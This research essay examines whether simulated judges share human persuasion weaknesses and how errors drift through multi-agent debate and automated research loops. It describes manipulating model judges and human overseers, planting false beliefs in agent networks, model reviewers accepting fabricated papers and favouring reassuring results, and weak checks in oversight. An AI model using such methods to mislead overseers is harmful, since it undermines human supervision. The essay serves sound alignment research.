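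*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared people and models on real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, where one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

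The models' verdicts differed from the posters' on 41% to 46% of replies, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.08 and 0.18. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. But replies that introduced new material did better with people and worse with models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters and only 24% of models on average, although there were about 60 such replies. Models gave more weight than people to appeals to expertise, authority or personal experience. An argument that sounds like an expert's may therefore be more likely to mislead a model judge than a human one.

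All eight models were harder to persuade as outside observers, predicting whether a reply would persuade the poster, than in the role of the poster. As the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made far more mistakes by accepting replies that had failed (38% of all its verdicts) than by rejecting replies that had worked (8%). As an observer, it did almost exactly the reverse. A research loop could therefore get opposite verdicts from one model depending on whether it asks "Does this convince you?" or "Would this convince Maria?"

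### Models asked to act as particular people

The models on ChangeMyView had no information about the posters beyond their posts. Other experiments used digital twins, which are models given detailed information about a real person and are therefore closer to a simulated researcher.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made a "digital twin" of each person by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions, including ones about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the twins scored 0.748, the same model without any personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

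The twins also varied less than the people on 154 of the outcomes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Models often had a low average error because they stayed close to typical answers, not because they captured the individual.

Peng and colleagues found that the twins were better informed and more rational than the people they imitated. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic published experiment but not in a new experiment on the same effect. The model's training data probably included the classic result, so testing a simulated judge on famous biases could make it look more human than it is.

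Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins of people from the same pool and tested them for 16 effects that the people had shown. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11. In a test of anchoring, an arbitrary number had almost no influence on the twins' estimates of how many countries are in Africa. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time. Another test used a vaccine scenario to measure omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, compared with between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins for the five models with reported figures.

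The twins resisted the anchor largely because they knew the answer, which a research judge usually would not. Their lack of these biases therefore may not make them better research judges than faithful copies would be. Maria's record is also a weaker reason to trust her twin if the twin uses the model's reasoning in place of hers.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested how simulations of particular people respond to arguments. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each subject and gave their opinions again. Six models simulated every participant, using the person's demographic details, personality, familiarity with the subject and first opinion.

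On average, the simulations' final opinions roughly matched people's. Five of the six models showed no clear bias in either direction, although their typical error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The simulations changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of the comments had almost no correlation with people's rankings (between −0.04 and 0.02), so they did not help predict which comments a person would find convincing.

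This gap is serious because a developer who wants to know which arguments would fool Maria needs the simulation to respond to the same arguments as she does, even if it already predicts her final opinion well. The models also tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating, while people disagreed much more. A laboratory that simulated a varied group of researchers might therefore get less variety than it expected.

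Some models' answers also depended on which side the survey statement took, a weakness the people didn't show. Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points after reading the comments when the statement supported it, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. The real participants moved by 0.43 and 0.36 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

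All six models failed when they also had to guess a person's initial opinion. A research loop would often have to do this, because it would reach new questions on which nobody had recorded the real researcher's view.

### Training a model on human choices

Most of these simulations relied on instructions and background information. Training a model to imitate people might work better. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

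Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. It gave the choices people actually made a probability of about 64% (geometric mean), compared with 56% for Llama before the training and 57% for the specialised models. It also improved on Llama in kinds of experiment left out of its training. In one of these, on logical reasoning, which is closer to a judge's work, the probability was about 19%, up from about 15% for Llama. The 19% figure depends partly on how many answers people could choose from, but it leaves a lot of human reasoning unpredicted.

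Centaur's training covered areas such as memory, learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues don't report testing how it responds to persuasion. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest this may have been because Centaur is built on an older Llama model or because the format of their questions was unfamiliar to it.

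In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. For many uses this wouldn't matter, because a good prediction is useful however the model reaches it. It matters more for attacks, because two systems that reach the same answers in different ways can differ sharply on unusual inputs. An attacker would search among those inputs, where nobody has compared the model with people.

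### Images that fool machines and nudge people

The best evidence of an unexpected weakness shared by humans and models comes from vision. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether adversarial examples, subtly altered pictures that fool image classifiers, also affect people.

In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two altered versions of one picture and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture contained no cat. They could look for as long as they liked. They chose the version that classifiers scored as more cat-like 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The researchers had designed the changes to fool machines, without using any information about how people would respond.

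The overlap is real but small, since the same changes can reverse a classifier's answer. It may also depend on the kind of image. The earlier study *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people and classifiers agreed only weakly on images made to fool machines. Agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options.

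In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who worked on the 2023 experiments, treats the result as a warning that AI could learn to manipulate particular people. Nobody has shown that arguments transfer in the same way. If they do, an attacker who couldn't experiment on a real researcher could practise on models, and an attack on a simulated researcher might also affect the people supervising it.

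### Panels of people and models

The evidence suggests that simulated and human judges share some failures but not all. Length, links and signs of expertise can sway both people and models, but the two often disagree about which argument is convincing. This disagreement weakens the claim that a simulation will inherit its subject's particular mistakes. It doesn't make the simulation a safer judge, because current models clearly have weaknesses of their own.

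It does strengthen the case for panels that mix people and models. Suppose that Maria and a model each accept 20% of wrong arguments, and a loop keeps only what both accept. If they accept the same wrong arguments, 20% still get through, but if their mistakes are independent, only 4% do. The panel also rejects more right arguments. If each judge independently accepts 80% of them, the panel accepts only 64%. Adding a second model would probably help less than adding a person, because the models agreed closely with one another on ChangeMyView.

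People can read only a small share of what a large loop produces, so each judgement they make needs to be as useful as possible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made this part of its research programme. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at AISI, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of the expertise to verify an answer.

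AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes testing whether judges do better with more time, after discussion, or when researchers pool their verdicts. It also proposes measuring how much small changes to an input affect the outcome of oversight methods that involve people, such as debate.

Results so far conflict on whether to give more weight to confident judges. In Carro and colleagues' debates on little-known science, weighting votes by confidence improved accuracy. In the detective debates, the most confident people were right less than half the time. Confidence may be useful only when some judges know relevant facts instead of relying on the debaters.

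### The experiment that would settle the question

The most direct test would put the same arguments to people and to simulations of them. Pohl and colleagues did much of this, but on matters of opinion, where changing one's mind isn't necessarily an error. A decisive test would use research questions with known answers, newly written arguments that no model could have seen in training, and experienced researchers as participants.

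Each researcher would give an opinion, read a sound or unsound argument, and then give an opinion again. The simulation would do the same without seeing the researcher's responses. The experimenters would need to run the simulation with and without the researcher's first opinion, since current models depend heavily on it. They should also repeat some questions with the researchers weeks later, because people don't always make the same mistake twice, and a simulation can't be expected to match a researcher's answers more closely than the researcher's own repeated answers do.

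The most important measure is how many mistakes the simulated and human judges share. Suppose Maria and her simulation each accept 20 out of 100 wrong arguments. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 4 of those arguments would fool both of them. If 15 did, the simulation would share most of her weaknesses. An ordinary assistant should judge the same arguments too, because some of the overlap might come from arguments that would fool almost anyone.

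In a second stage, the experimenters would use a model to search for arguments that fool the simulation, then show Maria those arguments along with a random sample of the ones that failed. They would also collect arguments that fool Maria and try them on the simulation. Leaving out the failed arguments would give the experiment the same blind spot as the detective debates. The search is needed because a simulation could match Maria on every kind of argument that people and models already meet, and still be fooled by arguments that would never fool her.

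## Do errors grow or shrink as model outputs are reread?

A simulated judge's mistakes matter less if later readers notice them, as often happens in human science. In a research loop, the later readers are copies of the author or similar models, and their reading might remove mistakes over time or make them permanent.

### Patterns that need no adversary

Charlie Steiner treats HCH as a dynamical system, a process that repeatedly applies the same rule to its own results. In HCH, each step consists of a person reading some messages and writing another. A pattern in the messages she reads may reappear in the one she writes, and the next reader may pass it on. Steiner calls a set of messages an attractor if reading one of them leads the person to write another from the same set.

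A pattern lasts if people tend to correct small departures from it. Suppose that whenever Maria summarises a report, she keeps half of its caveats on average and adds one of her own. A report with ten caveats becomes a summary with six, and later copies of Maria reduce this to four, then three. A report with no caveats gains one, then averages 1.5, then 1.75. Both chains approach two caveats, however many the research warranted, even though no copy wants to mislead anyone. If one copy adds too many caveats, each later copy halves the excess, so the outcome barely changes.

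A sequence of flashing lights that made viewers reproduce it exactly would be a poor attractor, because one copying error could end it. Steiner therefore expects lasting patterns to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human tendencies. One might be a preference for tidy explanations, since a reader with that preference will tidy up whatever the previous copy left untidy. Unlike adversarial examples, such patterns arise without anyone searching for them, but Steiner thinks they are also more likely to disappear when the setup changes.

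Good patterns could persist in the same way, with careful answers prompting more careful answers. But Steiner doubts that one pattern of good reasoning would work for every question. He expects the longest-lived patterns to survive partly because of human psychology rather than their merits. A copy who deliberately looked for arguments that might change her mind would mostly find ones shaped by the same patterns.

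How much this matters depends on the depth of the tree. Each answer also depends on the question and on other answers, so no pattern is certain to survive. If a pattern has a 90% chance of passing from one answer to the next, it will last for about ten answers in a row on average. At 99%, it will last for about 100. A tree five levels deep may finish before a slow drift does much damage, but drift can do more damage in a research loop because the loop has no natural end.

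One commenter objected that if faithful copies of researchers would drift into a strange pattern, the researchers would presumably drift into it too. Steiner replied that all of HCH's members share the same psychology, which should make its patterns larger, stranger and longer-lasting. Its members also communicate through narrow channels, whereas a person passes nearly everything she knows to her future self. The commenter suggested imitating a whole community of researchers instead of a single researcher.

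### A table that rewrites itself

A commenter on Steiner's argument described a simpler version. People can exchange only a fixed set of messages, such as texts shorter than ten kilobytes, and a giant table lists a reply to each. Maria receives every message in turn and can look up as many replies as she likes before writing her own. Her replies form a second table, which she consults to write a third. If her replies exactly match the table she consulted, that table is a fixed point, and HCH has the same fixed points.

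The number of possible tables is finite, so if Maria always responds to the same material in the same way, some table will eventually recur and the process will repeat the same cycle from then on. That could take an extremely long time, since even ten possible messages allow ten billion tables.

The process need not settle on a single table. If Maria distrusts received opinion and always reverses the table's answer to "Is this method safe?", the answer will alternate between yes and no, and a tree one level deeper would give the opposite advice. Training each new table on a random mix of several earlier ones would probably lead to a stable mixture of answers. That stability would not be evidence that the answers are true, because Maria might reproduce a false answer just as reliably as a true one.

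### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured this kind of drift. A model received a text written by a person and rephrased it, continued it or took inspiration from it. A new instance then did the same to the result, for 50 steps. The researchers used six models and 20 starting texts, and tracked each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For each property they fitted the line

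final value = I + s × starting value.

If s lies between −1 and 1, the property approaches I / (1 − s) as the process repeats, whatever its starting value. In the example of Maria's caveats, I is 1 and s is 0.5 for each step, so the number of caveats approaches two. Every combination of model, task and property had such an equilibrium. The pull towards equilibrium was strongest when models could continue the text freely and weakest when they had to preserve its meaning.

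Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero as models reread outputs, so training can make these chains settle into states that developers want. But toxicity after a single step did not reliably predict where a chain would end. In one comparison, a Mistral model wrote less toxic text than a Llama model at first but much more toxic text after nine steps. These models are old, and the experiment measured style rather than truth.

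Models can also get stuck in cycles like the table's. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated paraphrasing settles into such cycles. Ko and Geiping (2026) describe the usual cycle as two steps long in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. In their own experiment, two instances of one model discussed controversial topics for 20 turns. In repeated runs, conversations with the same opening moved towards a style typical of the model.

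The best-known case is "spiritual bliss". Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's 2025 finding that over 90% of open conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols. One suggested explanation is that each instance slightly amplifies the other's positive tone, which fits Steiner's expectation that ordinary tendencies will appear in exaggerated form. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four newer models, each from a different developer, reach this state within the first half of a conversation and stay there.

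Those conversations had no task to limit drift. If open-ended work does increase drift, a loop that proves theorems should drift less than one that interprets safety tests.

### Groups that read one another's answers

Many experiments test whether groups become less accurate, which we can't determine from drift in style alone. Several instances answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Researchers often call this debate, although no instance has to defend an assigned side and no judge picks a winner.

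In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten different groups of three models from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The groups answered questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers compared a majority vote on the first answers with a majority vote after two rounds of discussion. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons and rose in nine, though many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. All ten groups got worse at common-sense questions, while six improved at mathematics.

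Individual models changed from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other member of the group had given it. Telling them they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not significantly help.

A vote on independent answers often works better than letting models read each other's answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave groups of five identical models seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy when every model could read all the others' answers.

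| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One instance alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on independent first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, nearly the whole gap between the first vote and the vote after two rounds of discussion came from the simple arithmetic set. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged 73.2% without discussion and 73.4% with it, while Llama still lost about 2.5 points. Discussion therefore did serious harm in some cases and very little in others, but it seldom improved much on the first vote.

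Choi and colleagues also explain why discussion might make no difference on average. They represent a model's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and add one to a count whenever another model gives that answer. A model with six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If it reads an answer from another model with the same belief, its expected chance becomes

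0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 60%.

When models in a group reread one another's answers, their average accuracy across many groups stays the same however often they do it. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Any one group may still drift towards the right answer or the wrong one. Its members' answers also become more alike, so a vote after discussion removes fewer errors than a vote before it.

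The calculation gives every answer equal weight, regardless of the reasoning behind it. If a correct answer counted double because its reasoning was better, the 60% would rise to 61.8% after one exchange, and if the wrong answer counted double because it was more persuasive, it would fall to 58.2%. As in the earlier example of three rounds of review, the direction depends on whether right or wrong arguments persuade readers more.

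### When discussion reduces errors

Researchers have found ways to give right answers this advantage. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves, within the same mathematical model, that discussion improves accuracy on average if the debating models report their confidence and are more confident when they are right. Starting with more varied answers also helps, because at least one of them is more likely to be right. Choi and colleagues improved results by helping groups keep correct answers between rounds.

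How much discussion helps also depends on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), discussion brought little improvement over voting for Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting improvement for the newer Qwen3-4B. Results from older models may therefore understate how much current ones can gain from reading each other's work.

Passing a text down a chain of models can also remove some errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each model could read and improve on all the earlier answers. Over three models, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because later models removed or softened correct details along with invented ones. An automated research loop could likewise produce write-ups that look better supported but are slightly less accurate.

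Early exchanges seem especially important. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that new errors peaked in the second round, just after models first read one another's answers. In later rounds, models made fewer new errors but often failed to correct existing ones. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that a wrong message pulls a model towards the same wrong answer, even when the model has enough evidence to correct it.

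Developers may be able to predict which arrangements of models are dangerous. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each model in a group responds to errors in what it reads, then used these responses to predict how errors would spread through the group. Across six arrangements, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method.

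### Different models, same mistakes

Using several different models helps against a monoculture only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

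Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But shared errors cause the same problem in a loop whether they come from shared training data or from a plausible wrong option.

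Shared mistakes also distort judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes. It underrated the more accurate ones because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken. A research loop that relied on such a judge could reject work that might have corrected the loop's errors.

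A majority vote can reject correct answers that some models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so anyone who could tell which model to believe would nearly always have had the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but these shared errors don't account for the whole gap, because the vote also included weaker models.

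Mixed groups have had some success. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, the group with one of each model improved by 5.6 points on general knowledge after discussion, the largest gain of any group. But it reached only 63.4%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, because adding weaker models lowered accuracy more than discussion raised it.

A developer would do better to combine models of similar, high ability, but Kim's results suggest that these are also the most likely to make the same mistakes. Discussion can make the models even more alike. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the models moved towards each other's style, and some had far more influence than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily swayed. It would be safer to record each model's judgement before it reads the others'.

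### Model reviewers and the papers they prefer

Most of these experiments used short questions with known answers. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, came closer to a research loop by simulating scientific publishing. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had a model write papers from the same keywords. The model predicted its results and wrote them up without running any experiments. Model reviewers scored all the papers from 1 to 10, read replies from simulated authors and revised their scores. A paper needed an average of at least 6 to be accepted.

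| Measure | Papers by people | Papers by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from model reviewers | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Share that model reviewers accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Preferred by model reviewers, same keywords | 26% | 66% |
| Preferred by human readers, 15 selected pairs | 56.7% | 33.3% |

The human readers saw the 15 pairs in which the model reviewers had most strongly favoured the model's paper. This makes the disagreement striking, but we can infer little from it about how often people would disagree over ordinary pairs. Reviewers built on models from three other developers also favoured model-written papers.

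Style accounts for some of it. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. If authors in a loop revise their work to satisfy these reviewers, their writing will move towards the style the reviewers already like, as in Steiner's model.

Human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts used more words about subjects such as bias, attacks and limitations. The model's own papers, which kept a positive tone, scored higher when they used more of these words. The lower scores for human-written papers are a serious problem for alignment research, because part of its purpose is to report bad news. If reviewers accepted 80% of reassuring papers and 60% of worrying ones, and the loop started with equal numbers of each, more than twice as many reassuring papers as worrying ones would pass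 three independent reviews.

Review also improved the papers. Human readers checked 174 problems that rewriting could have fixed and found improvement in 81. Yet the model reviewers accepted all 22 of the initially rejected papers that the model had written within two rounds of revision, which means many passed with problems remaining. About 5% of the human-written papers had still not been accepted after five revisions, including one that ICLR had actually accepted.

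Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, found that model reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82.0%.

### Checks from inside and outside the system

An experiment can break a pattern that rereading would preserve, because its result doesn't depend on what the last copy wrote. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) looked for such checks in published "AI scientist" systems, which carry out several stages of research with little human help. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that their findings were new.

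Nine systems ran a closed loop, using their own results to decide what to do next. Seven mainly repeated runs mechanically. An eighth system's developers claimed that it checked its results, but they offered no outside confirmation. The ninth had an externally validated check inside the loop, but it was built before language-model agents existed. The survey therefore found no modern system with such a check, which would best protect a loop from its own mistakes.

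This doesn't show that such loops are impossible. The survey covers a small sample of public systems, mostly in computer science, and its coders agreed less about how autonomous each system was than about what its developers had released. Anthropic's automated researchers did have a separate program to score their attempts, but only for failures that already had benchmarks.

Adding another model to check the work helps somewhat. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave research agents credible-looking material that supported false conclusions, and the agents sometimes adopted those conclusions in their reports. They did so less often when they were told to verify evidence, or when a second agent with a search tool checked the report claim by claim, but neither measure stopped it completely.

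### Planting a false argument and following it

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a direct test. It used 540 invented false claims, each stating that some made-up thing belonged to a category. In each group, one model promoted a claim to five others that were not instructed to favour it. All six models could exchange messages, keep private notes and search a shared collection of articles. Any model that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could then find.

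| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Testing a model alone would have given almost no warning of this. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and even claims the researchers designed to be impossible persuaded 82% of the Qwen models. Mathematical claims persuaded the smallest share of these models, at 72%.

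In a further test with two smaller models, the promoter stopped after round five. The remaining models could reread the articles and reconsider until round ten, but acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility.

Defences worked better when they addressed the particular claim. With no defence, 84.4% of models accepted the claim. A general reminder to think independently reduced this to 79.7%, articles refuting the claim to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every model to 27.8%. A research loop could send such a correction only after someone discovered the error.

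These models couldn't test a claim about something that didn't exist, and accepting several consistent reports about an unfamiliar product is not very unreasonable. But a research loop can sometimes run an experiment. A direct test should therefore plant an argument that has a known flaw and concerns a question the loop could investigate, such as whether a training method improves honesty. The flaw might be a control group that differs from the treated group in some overlooked way.

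The experimenters would run the loop for perhaps 50 rounds, with instances writing papers, reviewing them and building on those accepted. Other runs would start with a sound argument of similar length and style, or with no planted argument. Comparing the runs would show whether the loop preserves good reasoning better than bad. Further runs could use several different models, ask for independent verdicts before discussion, or add an outside experiment every few rounds. The experimenters would need to repeat each version many times, because the same loop might correct the error in one run and entrench it in another.

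The experimenters would have to trace which conclusions would change if the flawed argument were withdrawn. Counting citations would not be enough, since a later paper may rely on the false conclusion without naming its source. They should also remove the argument partway through some runs to see whether its conclusion persists. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) usefully defines failure as a false consensus, in which the share of a group's members adopting an error stays above a set threshold for several rounds in a row.

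The main result would be a growth rate, the number of papers relying on the flawed argument in one round divided by the number in the round before. After ten rounds, a rate of 0.8 would reduce the number of such papers to 11% of its starting value, while a rate of 1.1 would increase it to 2.6 times that value. The sound argument's growth rate must be measured too, because when the loop produces more papers each round, the flawed argument can appear in more of them even as the sound argument spreads faster.
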